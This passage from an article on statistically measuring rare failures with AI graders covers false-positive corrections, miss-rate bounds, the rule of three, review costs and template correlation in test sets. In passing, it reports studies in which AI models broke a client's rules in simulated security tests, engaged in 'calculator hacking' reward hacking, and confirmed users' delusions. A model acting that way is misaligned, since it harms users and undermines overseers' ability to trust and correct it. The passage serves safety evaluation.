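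Real studies also produce negative corrected rates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a grader checked whether recommended items were in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the film dataset MovieLens, the estimate of f was based on three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the formula for the variance of the corrected rate, which has one term for each source of uncertainty:

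variance = [flag rate × (1 − flag rate) / n + p² × Se × (1 − Se) / m + (1 − p)² × f × (1 − f) / r] / (Se − f)²

Here m is the number of known failures used to estimate Se, and p is the corrected rate. The uncertainty in Se is multiplied by p², which is tiny when failures are rare, while the uncertainty in f is multiplied by (1 − p)², which is close to 1. In the running example, with only 100 known failures, the term for f still makes up more than 99% of the variance. The standard error is about 0.033%, or 33 times the true failure rate.

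Edwards and colleagues work through a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The test's validation study included only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. The corrected rate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, and about four-fifths of the variance came from having only those 32 people.

The correction can also fail when its denominator, the difference between the grader's flag rates on failures and on acceptable outputs, is close to zero. If a grader flags 0.2% of some subtle kind of failure and 0.1% of acceptable outputs, the denominator is 0.001, so the formula multiplies any error in the numerator by 1,000. If the grader flags nothing, the formula can't recover the failure rate at all. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studied a grader that checks AI agents handling customers' transactions, encountered this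 case and concluded that a flag rate near zero is almost no evidence of the true failure rate.

All of this assumes that f is the same in the labelled set as in the batch. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) found different false-positive rates for the same grader in two audits. The study gave eight AI models simulated security tests that they could complete only by breaking the client's rules. A script proved some of the violations, and a grader built on Claude Sonnet 5 read the remaining runs. On 100 runs labelled by five people, the grader's false-positive rate was 34.6%, mostly because of borderline cases on which the labellers disagreed. In a second audit, which used runs from the main experiment, the rate was 9.5%.

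With the 9.5% false-alarm rate, the correction made a modest difference where violations were common. The grader flagged 49.2% of the runs it read from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the correction raised the estimated share of that model's runs that stayed within the rules from 34.4% to 38.1%. The grader flagged only 9.3% of the runs it read from Trinity Large Thinking, which is below the false-alarm rate, so the corrected violation rate was negative and the researchers' formula set it to zero. With the 34.6% false-alarm rate, the corrected violation rate would have been negative for six of the eight models. Caldwell and colleagues keep the uncorrected estimates as their main result and report the corrected ones only as a sensitivity analysis, which checks how much the results depend on an assumption.

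### Newer methods

In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) propose a pass-or-fail test of whether a system's failure rate is below a tolerated level, rather than a corrected rate. They calculate the flag rate expected at exactly that level, then subtract a margin for uncertainty in the flag rate, Se and f. The system passes if its observed flag rate is below the result. The margin grows when there are few labels, so a developer with little data is less likely to pass an unsafe system by luck. The method assumes that the human labels are correct and that the labelled and unlabelled outputs are random samples from the same source.

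Suppose the tolerated failure rate in the running example is 1 in 10,000 and the developer's estimates of Se and f are exactly right. A system failing at that rate would have a flag rate of about 0.11%, and subtracting the margin gives a passing mark of about 0.06%. False alarms alone produce a flag rate of 0.1%, so even a system with no failures would fail the test.

Feng and colleagues also derive a condition under which using a grader gives a more powerful test than using the human labels alone. When failures are rare and the tolerated level is close to the true failure rate, the condition reduces to the false-positive rate being lower than the failure rate. The running example doesn't meet this condition, because its false-positive rate is 100 times the failure rate. Feng and colleagues show that a test using estimated error rates is always less powerful than one using the true error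 rates, and they call the difference the "Oracle Gap". Their proofs rely on normal approximations, which they warn may lose precision when failures are rare.

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the failure rate, Se and f together by choosing the values that make all the observed labels most likely. They restrict Se and f to ranges that are plausible given the human labels, normally 75% credible intervals. This keeps a few odd labels from pulling the estimate to absurd values, and the estimated failure rate can't go below zero. The estimate will be somewhat biased if the true error rates lie outside those ranges. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with existing methods. A version that estimates error rates separately for cases where the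 grader is more or less confident reduced it by up to about 30%.

These gains are useful, especially when labels are scarce, but they are small compared with the problem of rare failures. With 10 false alarms among 10,000 labelled acceptable outputs, the allowed range for f would be about 0.07% to 0.15%. Across 10 million outputs, the number of false alarms could therefore vary by about 7,500, while real failures would account for only 95 flags. In Shen and colleagues' analysis, when the constraints are slightly wrong, an error in f causes (1 − p) / p times as much bias as an equal error in Se, or about 100,000 times as much here.

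*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes another approach, PPI++, which doesn't require estimates of the grader's error rates. It starts from the failure rate in a labelled sample and adjusts it by the difference in flag rate between the whole batch and that sample. But a random sample of 10,000 outputs would usually contain no severe failures, so the estimate would be only the adjustment, a small difference between two flag rates that both come almost entirely from false alarms.

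### The likelihood ratio wall

A developer might give up on measuring the rate and ask only that the flags be worth reading. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, shows how demanding that is. The paper is about tools that US courts use to predict which defendants will commit violence before trial, but the result follows from Bayes' theorem and holds for any yes-or-no flag. The likelihood ratio is Se / f, or how many times more often the tool flags a true case than a false one. For a share v of the flags to be correct:

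Se / f ≥ (v / (1 − v)) × ((1 − p) / p)

If v is 50%, the ratio must be at least 99 at a base rate of 1%, and at least 99,999 at a base rate of 1 in 100,000. Pollanen estimates that current court tools reach 2 to 6. The grader in the running example reaches 950, which is very good but still about 100 times too low for the 1 in 100,000 base rate. To reach the required ratio with the same sensitivity, it could raise no more than 95 false alarms in 10 million outputs.

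Recalibrating the scores so that outputs scored at 20% are failures 20% of the time doesn't help, because it leaves the outputs in the same order. Raising the threshold can help. At the higher threshold considered earlier, with a sensitivity of 50% and a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the ratio of sensitivity to false-positive rate rises to 5,000, but the grader misses ten times as many failures.

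This limit applies to a single flag from a single check. If a second check makes independent errors, the two ratios multiply, so a second ratio of about 105 would be enough for half of the twice-flagged outputs to be real failures. A second pass by the same model usually won't achieve this, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes.

### False alarms at MagicSchool

MagicSchool makes AI tools for schools, and its graders look for problems such as unsafe replies to students, false claims and answers that break off. They work after the fact, sending flags to analysts who decide whether a product needs to change. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened as real failures became rare. Over six months, the graders made 2.5 million checks and reported 140,000 failures, 94% of which a second model did not corroborate. A vendor's upgrade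 to the model behind the factual-accuracy grader once cut the pass rate from 97% to 11% in a day, and staff had to spend time establishing that the products hadn't got worse.

The company now runs most graders up to five times with the same model and reports a failure only if all the runs agree. It also uses whichever model works best for each grader's task and instructs many graders to pass anything debatable. On 2,482 synthetic test cases, the 21 graders originally raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 (0.6%) were correct. After the changes, they raised 88, of which 43 (49%) were correct.

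To check that the new versions of the graders still caught failures, Rohlfs and colleagues wrote 570 flagrant ones, and the graders caught them all. But these cases were deliberately unambiguous, so they provide little evidence about subtler failures. Requiring every run to agree also means that a failure goes to a lower-priority list if even one run doesn't flag it. The reduction in false alarms may be somewhat overstated, because the team chose the new settings using the same 2,482 cases and checked the old flags partly with fixed rules but the new ones entirely by hand.

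The 49% also depends on how common failures were in the test. There were roughly 52,000 checks (2,482 cases by 21 graders), so the 43 confirmed failures amount to about 1 in 1,200. The 45 false alarms give a false-positive rate of about 0.09%, almost the same as in the running example. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, only about 1% of the flags from a grader with that false-positive rate would be correct, even if it never missed a failure.

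### Checking every flag by hand

A developer who needs to find severe failures can have people review everything the grader flags. In the running example, they would do about 10,095 reviews, or 106 for each real failure. If the reviewers make no mistakes, they remove every false alarm, so uncertainty about f no longer matters. The developer then has a 95% chance of finding at least one failure if the grader is expected to catch three. This lowers the rate detection limit from roughly 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 3.2 million. Correcting the flag rate could not lower it that far with any feasible amount of labelling.

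However, reviewers make mistakes. If they wrongly confirmed 1% of the false alarms, they would add about 100 false failures to the 95 real ones. Reviewing only a random sample of 1,000 flags would take less work. The sample would include about 9 real failures, enough to estimate the number of caught failures to within about a third, but the other 86 or so would go unread.

Reviewing flags can't recover a failure that the grader passed. At low base rates, the false-positive rate limits how low a failure rate the developer can measure from the flags, and the miss rate limits how many failures the developer can catch. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth would cut the reviews to about 1,100, but the grader would still miss five failures. Halving the sensitivity would let through about 52 failures instead of 5, yet the number of flags would fall only from 10,095 to about 10,047, well within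 ordinary random variation. Reviewers would confirm about 48 failures instead of 95, and a developer who hadn't measured the sensitivity separately couldn't distinguish that result from a batch with half as many failures.

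## When does a small miss rate decide the outcome?

How low a grader's miss rate must be depends on how many severe failures occur and how much harm each one can do.

### Counting expected misses

If a developer screens N outputs, N × p of them are failures on average, and the grader passes a share 1 − Se of those:

expected misses = N × p × (1 − Se)

Any one output has a probability of p × (1 − Se) of being a missed failure. If outputs are independent, the chance that none of the N is a missed failure is (1 − p × (1 − Se)) to the power N. For rare failures, this is almost exactly exp(−expected misses), so:

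chance of at least one miss = 1 − exp(−expected misses)

Take a billion outputs with a base rate of 1 in 10 million, which gives 100 failures on average.

| Sensitivity | Expected misses | Chance of at least one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 99.3% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 1% |

The running example also has 100 failures, though among only 10 million outputs. The same table applies to it because the table depends only on the product of volume and base rate.

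Independence is a strong assumption. If all 100 failures came from one user repeating the same trick, the grader might well catch all of them or none. If it had a 99% chance of recognising the trick, the expected number of misses would still be one, but the grader would have a 1% chance of missing all 100 failures, rather than the 63% chance of missing at least one that it would have if misses were independent.

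For the simpler case with no grader, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) predicts incidents by multiplying query volume by failure probability. The prediction depends heavily on what counts as a failure. In 9,000 responses per model to 90 test prompts, GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.10% of the time and Gemma almost never did, but Gemma had the higher rate of failing to refuse, at 14.14%. Counting gibberish as a failure would therefore raise the predicted number of incidents for GPT-OSS but barely change it for Gemma.

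A developer can also start from the chance of a miss that would be tolerable, t, and solve for the sensitivity:

required sensitivity = 1 + ln(1 − t) / (N × p)

The logarithm is negative, so the result is below 1.

| Expected failures (N × p) | Sensitivity for a 50% chance of any miss | For a 10% chance | For a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 89.5% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 93.1% | 98.95% | 99.90% |
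| 100 | 99.3% | 99.89% | 99.990% |
| 10,000 | 99.993% | 99.9989% | 99.9999% |

With 0.1 expected failures, the developer could meet the 10% tolerance with no grader. Ten times as many expected failures require a miss rate one-tenth as high. The period also matters. A developer who screens a billion outputs every week would face 5,200 failures a year at the same base rate, and would need a sensitivity of about 99.998% to keep the chance of missing any of them to 10%. Two graders that each catch 97% of failures would together catch 99.9%, but only if their misses were independent.

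### What rarity changes

At a fixed volume, a lower base rate means fewer misses, although people often argue that it makes even a small miss rate decisive. In the next table, the volume is fixed at a billion outputs, the sensitivity at 99% and the false-positive rate at 0.1%.

| Base rate | Failures | Expected misses | Chance of at least one miss | Flags to review per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
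| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 10,000 | almost 100% | 2 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 100 | almost 100% | about 100 |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 1 | 63% | about 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 | 0.01 | 1% | about 1 million |

The figures in the last column get worse as failures get rarer. Pollanen gives a version of this figure for courts, the "Number Needed to Detain", which is how many flagged defendants a court must detain to prevent one violent offence. It equals 1 divided by the positive predictive value, so it rises as the offence gets rarer, even if the tool misses the same share of offenders.

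Rare failures matter when a model answers enough prompts to produce many of them. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) considers prompts that lead to an unsafe answer about once in a million attempts. A developer who samples ten answers to such a prompt has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of seeing an unsafe one. If users send the prompt a million times, there is a 63% chance of at least one unsafe answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) likewise found that a "safe" model's harmful outputs are often rare but would still occur at the scale of a deployed product.

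A small miss rate also matters when a single failure can do great harm. If one type of failure is 100 times rarer than another but 10,000 times as harmful, the same miss rate leads to 100 times as much expected harm.

The miss rate is also hard to check when failures are rare. Suppose the developer in the billion-output case managed to find all 100 failures and tested the grader on them. A grader with a sensitivity of 99% would have about a 37% chance of catching all 100, and one with a sensitivity of 99.9% would have about a 90% chance. A perfect score would therefore not be enough to tell which grader the developer had, even though the first has ten times the miss rate of the second.

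Randomly chosen outputs are even less informative. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) examined a mental-health chatbot whose safety classifier looks for signs of suicidal thoughts and self-harm. To bound the cases that the whole system missed, clinicians reviewed 600 random conversations without knowing how the system had labelled them. The study reports an upper bound of 0.5% of all conversations, using the standard 3/n bound for a sample of n that contains no such case. If 0.05% of a product's conversations contained such signs, a grader that missed all of them would still be well within that bound.

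### How common serious events are in use

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of a mental-health emergency in a given week: about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) puts the number of weekly users at more than one billion. If the 2025 rates still hold, they correspond to about 700,000 and 1.5 million people a week.

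*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Claude models to rate 1.5 million conversations from December 2025 and found severe "reality distortion potential", such as Claude confirming a user's delusions, in 0.076% of them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic, including "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training rewards the model).

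| Event | Published rate | What it implies at scale | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% of weekly users | 700,000 people a week among 1 billion users | OpenAI |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% of weekly users | 1.5 million people a week among 1 billion users | OpenAI |
| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% of conversations | 76,000 a day in 100 million conversations | Sharma and colleagues |
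| Calculator hacking by GPT-5.4 | 0.035% of responses | 35,200 in 100 million responses | Williams and colleagues |

The first two rows count people at risk, so estimating a base rate of failures from them also requires knowing how often ChatGPT gives such people dangerous answers. The 2025 announcement reports that an update reduced undesired answers about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65%, but it doesn't give the rate that remained in ordinary traffic. It also reports a score of 91% on test conversations, but OpenAI chose these because they were likely to go wrong and warns that they are not representative. As a hypothetical example, if each of the 1.5 million people had one high-risk conversation a week and 1 in 1,000 got a dangerous answer, there would be 1,500 failures a week, and a grader with a sensitivity of 99% would miss 15 of them.

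Misses also affect the figure in the third row. To save computation, Sharma and colleagues first had a smaller model discard irrelevant conversations, and it kept almost 90% of those with any moderate or severe signs. If it lost a tenth of the severe distortion cases, the true number would be about 84,000 a day rather than 76,000. The larger model that rated the remaining conversations may have erred in the other direction. More than 95% of its ratings were within one severity level of a human's, but it could still have rated many moderate cases as severe.

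All four events are at least 35 times as common as the failures in the running example. Rarer events are hard to count. Williams and colleagues set a detection threshold of about 0.003%, or 1 in 33,000 responses, for new kinds of misaligned behaviour. A behaviour just below that threshold could occur almost 30,000 times in a billion responses.

For the most serious cases, companies tend to publish the number they caught. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that OpenAI gave no baseline for that figure. If 200 referrals were 95% of the cases that warranted one, OpenAI missed about 11, and if they were half, it missed 200.

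### Why the share of acceptable outputs is no reassurance

In the running example, 99.99995% of the outputs that the grader passes are acceptable. Statisticians call this share the negative predictive value. It is high largely because 99.999% of the outputs were acceptable before any screening.

| Screening | Acceptable share of passed outputs | Chance that a passed output is a severe failure | Factor by which screening cuts the risk |
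|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.999% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |
| Sensitivity 50% | 99.9995% | 1 in 200,000 | 2 |
| Sensitivity 95% | 99.99995% | 1 in 2 million | 20 |
| Sensitivity 99.9% | 99.999999% | 1 in 100 million | 1,000 |

The second column would look excellent even if the grader flagged outputs at random. The last column shows how much the grader reduces the risk. When failures are rare and the false-positive rate is low, this factor is close to 1 / (1 − Se), whatever the exact base rate. Raising sensitivity from 95% to 99.9% therefore divides the remaining risk by 50.

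To judge the remaining risk, a developer needs to know both the number of failures and the factor by which the grader reduces undetected failures. A twentyfold reduction leaves 0.05 expected misses if there was one failure, and 500 if there were 10,000.

### Setting the threshold by cost

OpenAI explains in its mental-health estimates that it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations. How many are worth tolerating depends on how severe the failures are.

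Suppose an output has a probability q of being a severe failure. Reviewing it costs a fixed amount, and leaving it unread costs q times the harm of a miss on average. The two are equal at:

break-even probability = cost of a review / cost of a miss

The developer should review every output whose probability of failure is higher than this. If a review prevents only part of the harm, only that part counts as the cost of a miss.

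Suppose a review costs $5. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that reviewers consider the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, so a review may take more than a glance. If a miss costs $1 million, reviewing an output breaks even when the chance that it is a failure is 1 in 200,000. The base rate in the running example is 1 in 100,000, so without a grader it would be worth spending $50 million to read all 10 million outputs and prevent $100 million of harm. With the grader, the developer spends about $50,000 on reviewing flagged outputs and prevents $95 million of harm. Reading the outputs the grader passed would cost another $50 million and prevent only $5 million of harm, so it would not be worthwhile.

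If a miss costs $100 million, the break-even probability falls to 1 in 20 million. The probability for passed outputs, 1 in 2 million, is ten times higher. Reading them all would cost $50 million but would prevent $500 million of harm. The grader's error rates are the same in both cases, but its 5% miss rate is unacceptable in this one.

The same comparison works for choosing between thresholds. The next table uses the running example and the higher threshold, which has a sensitivity of 50% and a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

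| Change | Extra reviews | Extra catches | Reviews per extra catch | Worthwhile if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From no screening to the higher threshold | 1,050 | 50 | 21 | $105 |
| From the higher threshold to the running example's | 9,045 | 45 | 201 | $1,005 |
| From the running example's threshold to reading everything | 9,989,905 | 5 | about 2 million | about $10 million |

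The running example takes an average of 106 reviews per catch across all its flags, but 201 per catch for the flags that the lower threshold adds. The second figure is the one to compare with the harm of a miss, because an average can make a threshold look worthwhile even when its last few thousand flags aren't worth reviewing.

In principle, the developer could keep lowering the threshold until the last output flagged had the break-even probability. That requires scores that are accurate as probabilities, even at 1 in 200,000, and checking a score that low would take hundreds of thousands of labelled outputs. Comparing a few thresholds is easier, though it still requires enough known failures to estimate how many more each lower threshold would catch. If the grader blocks outputs automatically instead of sending them to a reviewer, each false alarm refuses a legitimate request, which may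 cost far more than $5.

### Failures that recur and failures that are final

A developer can afford to miss some failures if the same cause will soon produce more. If a fault in a model causes k failures and the grader's misses are independent, then:

chance of at least one catch = 1 − (1 − Se)^k

A grader with a sensitivity of only 10% has a 95% chance of catching at least one of 29 failures. On average it misses nine before its first catch, and then the developer can look for the cause. Calculator hacking is common enough to be caught this way. At the rate that Williams and colleagues measured, a million responses would contain about 350 cases, and even this grader would flag about 35. For such failures, the drawback of low sensitivity is the harm done before the first catch, which is small if each case does little harm.

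Repetition helps much less if the grader misses the same kind of failure every time.

For some failures, a single miss is enough to cause serious harm. Someone who obtains working instructions for a weapon doesn't need to ask again, and the developer can't undo the harm by fixing the model afterwards. Repeated attempts can therefore help an attacker. Suppose every attempt produces a harmful answer, and a grader blocks each one with 99% probability, independently of the others. After 100 attempts, the user has a 63% chance of having received at least one harmful answer. If the developer bans the user at the first flag, that chance falls to 1%, because the user succeeds only if the grader misses the first attempt.

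That calculation assumes an immediate ban. OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately once it determines that a user has committed a bannable offence, but human reviewers may first have to assess the flag. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing content among millions of ChatGPT messages. If the harm happens before anyone reads the flag, the outcome is the same as if the grader had missed it. For final failures, the share a developer stops is therefore the grader's sensitivity multiplied by the share of caught failures that someone acts on in time. With a sensitivity of 99.9% and timely action on 90% of the catches, about 10 of every 100 failures still cause harm, and a perfect grader would barely lower that number.

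## How many known failures does it take to bound the miss rate?

A developer who expects 100 severe failures and wants at most a 10% chance of missing any needs a grader with a miss rate of about 1 in 950. Showing that a grader has a lower miss rate requires testing it on more known failures.

### The zero-miss bound

Suppose the grader flags all n known failures in a test. Its miss rate, m, could still be above zero. If the known failures are a random sample and the grader's errors on them are independent, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − m)^n. The upper bound is the miss rate at which a perfect score would have only a 5% chance:

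(1 − m)^n = 0.05

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a grader catches all 29 known failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is 9.8%. A grader that misses 10% of failures would have a 4.7% chance of catching all 29. The 95% confidence level means that the method gives too low a bound at most one time in 20, not that this particular grader's miss rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound.

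Taking logarithms gives a shortcut. The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small m the logarithm of 1 − m is close to −m, so:

m ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in a 1983 article, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells the article's main example. A contrast agent used in X-ray imaging causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in its first 167 patients. By the rule of three, its risk could still be as high as 1.8%, or 12 times that of the old one. The old agent would have had a 78% chance of causing no serious reactions in 167 patients.

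*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule of three to surgeons for samples of more than 30. For a sample of 30, the rule gives an upper bound of 10%, compared with an exact 9.5%, and for a sample of 10 it gives 30%, compared with 26%. The rule is always cautious, because its bound is higher than the exact one.

| To show a miss rate under | Known failures needed with no misses | Known failures needed with one miss |
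|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Bounding the miss rate at 1 in 950 would take about 2,800 known failures, and the grader would have to flag all of them. With 10,000 expected failures instead of 100, the same 10% tolerance would take about 284,000 known failures.

Good graders often fail these tests. A grader with a true miss rate of 0.5% meets the 1% target but has only a 22% chance of flagging all 299 failures. A second grader, with a true miss rate of 0.1%, still has only a 74% chance. If the developer decides in advance to use 473 failures and allow one miss, the second grader's chance of passing rises to 92%.

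### When the grader misses some

The one-miss column uses the same reasoning as the zero-miss bound. The bound is now the miss rate at which one miss or none would have a 5% chance:

(1 − m)^n + n × m × (1 − m)^(n − 1) = 0.05

For k misses, the left side has k + 1 terms, one for each number of misses from 0 to k. The solution is the upper end of the one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval, which statistical software computes as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. Many programs return a two-sided 95% interval by default, which leaves 2.5% on each side. When a grader catches 29 out of 29 failures, the upper end of the two-sided interval is 11.9%, compared with 9.8% for the one-sided interval.

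GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) use the one-sided bound in *CORE-RL* to certify control software trained by reinforcement learning when the buyer can't inspect how the software works. They chose it because its stated confidence holds at every sample size, whereas intervals based on the normal distribution are often too narrow for rates near 0 or 1. To show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence, they need 45 trials if none fail, 77 if one fails, 105 if two fail and 306 if ten fail.

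The normal approximation is least accurate for the best graders. Its usual formula for a one-sided 95% upper bound adds 1.64 standard errors to the observed miss rate. If a grader catches every known failure, the estimated standard error is zero, so the upper bound is 0% whether the test had 3 failures or 3,000. With one miss in 100, the formula gives an upper bound of 2.6%, while the exact bound is 4.7%.

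### The 29-of-29 test

The 29-of-29 test for crack inspectors came out of work on the Space Shuttle. Parker, Koshti and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation (NDE)*, trace the method to a 1973 study by Bishop, in which five to seven inspectors per technique examined 420 fatigue cracks in aluminium specimens.

Few of Bishop's cracks were the same size, so Bishop sorted them by size, found a large group in which an inspector had missed few enough to show 90% detection with 95% confidence, and reported the smallest crack in that group as the detectable size. One group ran from 0.017 to 0.178 inches deep. Deep cracks are easier to find, so they could raise the group's detection rate enough to hide poor detection of the shallow ones.

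NASA's current version, which Parker and colleagues trace to a 1982 paper by Rummel, avoids this problem by using 29 cracks of the same nominal size, mixed with uncracked specimens. AFGROW's *Basic Considerations in Quantifying NDI Capability*, part of a handbook on aircraft design, adds that in the 1970s engineers tried to build whole detection curves from such tests but gave up because they needed too many cracked specimens.

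An inspector who misses one of the 29 cracks can continue to 46 and pass by finding 45. Each stage gives 95% confidence on its own, but the second chance lowers the overall confidence to about 93%, because an inspector who finds exactly 90% of cracks has a 4.7% chance of passing at 29 and a further 2.5% chance of passing at 46. A developer who keeps adding known failures after each miss until the bound looks acceptable lowers the confidence even more.

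AFGROW's *Sample Size Requirements* states that the sample size is the number of different cracks, because repeated inspections of one crack are not independent. Inspecting 29 cracks twice still gives a sample size of 29, and the same applies to running a grader twice on 29 failures.

Tests of crack inspection can use fewer flaws if they record the strength of the signal, rather than only whether the inspector found the crack. NASA has published guidance for such tests with fewer than 29 flaws. A developer could similarly check how far above the threshold the known failures score. But estimating how many other failures would score below it requires assuming a shape for the distribution of scores, which is risky because grader scores tend to bunch.

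### Only failures count

The miss rate is a share of failures, so even a million labelled acceptable outputs provide no information about it.

This makes random labelling extremely labour-intensive. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, people would have to label about 30 million outputs to find 299 failures. At a minute each, that would take one person about 250 working years. The running example has only 100 failures in its 10 million outputs, so even if the grader caught every one, the bound would be 3%. To find all 100, people would have to label the whole batch, and the developer would no longer need the grader for it.

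| Base rate | Labels needed to find 29 failures | Labels needed to find 299 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 290 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 29,000 | about 300,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.9 million | about 30 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 290 million | about 3 billion |

The developer also can't use failures that the grader found. In the running example, reviewers confirm 95 failures among the flagged outputs. If the developer tested the grader on those, it would catch all 95, giving an apparent upper bound of 3.1% on the miss rate, although the true miss rate is 5%. Known failures have to come from a source that doesn't depend on whether this grader flagged them.

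### A worked example from benchmark auditing

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) planned a test of this kind in detail in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*. Their graders read transcripts of AI agents taking benchmarks and look for flaws in the benchmarks, such as an answer left in a file the agent can open. In the appendix, they calculate how many transcripts people need to label for three purposes.

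To rule out a flaw rate above 5% after finding no flaws, a reviewer who catches every flaw needs 59 transcripts. A reviewer who catches 80% of flaws needs about 75, and a grader that catches half needs about 120, because a missed flaw looks the same as no flaw. These figures assume that people check every flag and remove all false alarms.

The second purpose is to estimate how common a flaw is. About 200 transcripts are enough to get within 5 percentage points of the true rate if that rate is below 10%.

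Sensitivity takes the most work to estimate because only transcripts that contain a flaw can be used. Mohl and colleagues calculate that about 100 confirmed flaws would be enough to estimate a sensitivity near 85% to within 8.5 percentage points, with a lower bound of about 78%. If 10% of transcripts have the flaw, people must read about 1,000 transcripts to find 100 with it.

The team therefore oversampled flagged transcripts, aiming to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged ones from each benchmark, and weighted the results to correct for this. Even so, 742 reviews produced only 111 confirmed flaws across four categories, with 62 in the largest and 10 in the smallest. With those 10, the 95% interval for one grader's sensitivity ran from 42% to 100%. The flaws in these benchmarks were thousands of times as common as the failures in the running example.

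Mohl and colleagues say their intervals use a normal approximation, and they warn that the intervals may be too narrow when flaws are very rare or graders very precise. At a catch rate of 85%, the approximation causes little error. For 85 catches out of 100, the usual formula gives plus or minus 7.0 points, while the exact interval runs from 76.5% to 91.4%. The published margin of 8.5 points matches the distance from 85% to the lower end of the exact interval. A grader for severe failures needs a catch rate of 99% or 100%, and at those rates a developer should use the exact bound.

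### Test failures made from templates

All these calculations assume that the test cases are independent. Developers who can't find enough real failures often write a few scenarios and have a language model produce many variants of each. The grader tends to catch or miss variants of the same scenario together, so each extra variant adds less information than a new scenario would.

Survey statisticians adjust for this by calculating an effective sample size. With equal numbers of cases per template:

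effective number = n / (1 + (cases per template − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the within-template correlation, which is 0 if results for variants of a template are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical. With 300 test failures, 30 from each of 10 templates, and a correlation of 0.5, the denominator is 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5, so the effective number of test failures is about 19.

| Within-template correlation | Effective number of failures | Bound if the grader flags all 300 |
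|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.05 | 122 | 2.4% |
| 0.1 | 77 | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

A perfect score that seems to put the miss rate below 1% therefore shows only that it is below 14%. Even a correlation of 0.05 more than doubles the bound. The adjustment is approximate because its formula comes from the variance of an average, not the exact calculation for zero misses, but it gives the right scale.

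Adding more variants of the same templates hardly lowers the bound. With 3,000 cases from the same 10 templates, the effective number of cases would still be about 20 and the bound 14%. Spreading the original 300 cases over 100 templates would raise the effective number to 150 and lower the bound to 2%. A developer with a fixed budget would therefore gain more from new scenarios than from more variants.

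Mohl and colleagues suggest that treating cases as independent may make intervals too wide when benchmarks are highly correlated, for example because a formula generated them. When a grader tends to catch or miss test failures together, the same assumption makes the intervals too narrow.

The correlation matters when the grader catches every known failure, but it is hard to measure then because there are no misses to check for clustering. One option is to raise the threshold until the grader misses some failures, then check whether those failures come from the same few templates. The correlation may differ at the original threshold, so it is safer to try several values for it. The most cautious choice is to count templates instead of cases, as in the last row of the table.

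### Starting from a prior

Bayesian statistics offers another way to interpret a perfect score. Before the test, the developer chooses a prior distribution that describes which miss rates seem plausible, and afterward updates it with the results. The usual choice is a beta distribution with parameters a and b, which Winkler and colleagues interpret as equivalent to having already seen a misses among a + b failures. After k misses in n new failures, the parameters become a + k and b + n − k.

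The result directly gives a probability for the miss rate, such as a 95% probability that it is below 2%. But with few known failures, the result depends heavily on the prior. The next table compares three priors. A uniform prior (a = 1, b = 1) treats all miss rates as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior (a = 0.5, b = 0.5) gives extra weight to rates near 0 and 100%. The optimistic prior (a = 1, b = 99) represents a developer who expects the grader to miss about 1% of failures.

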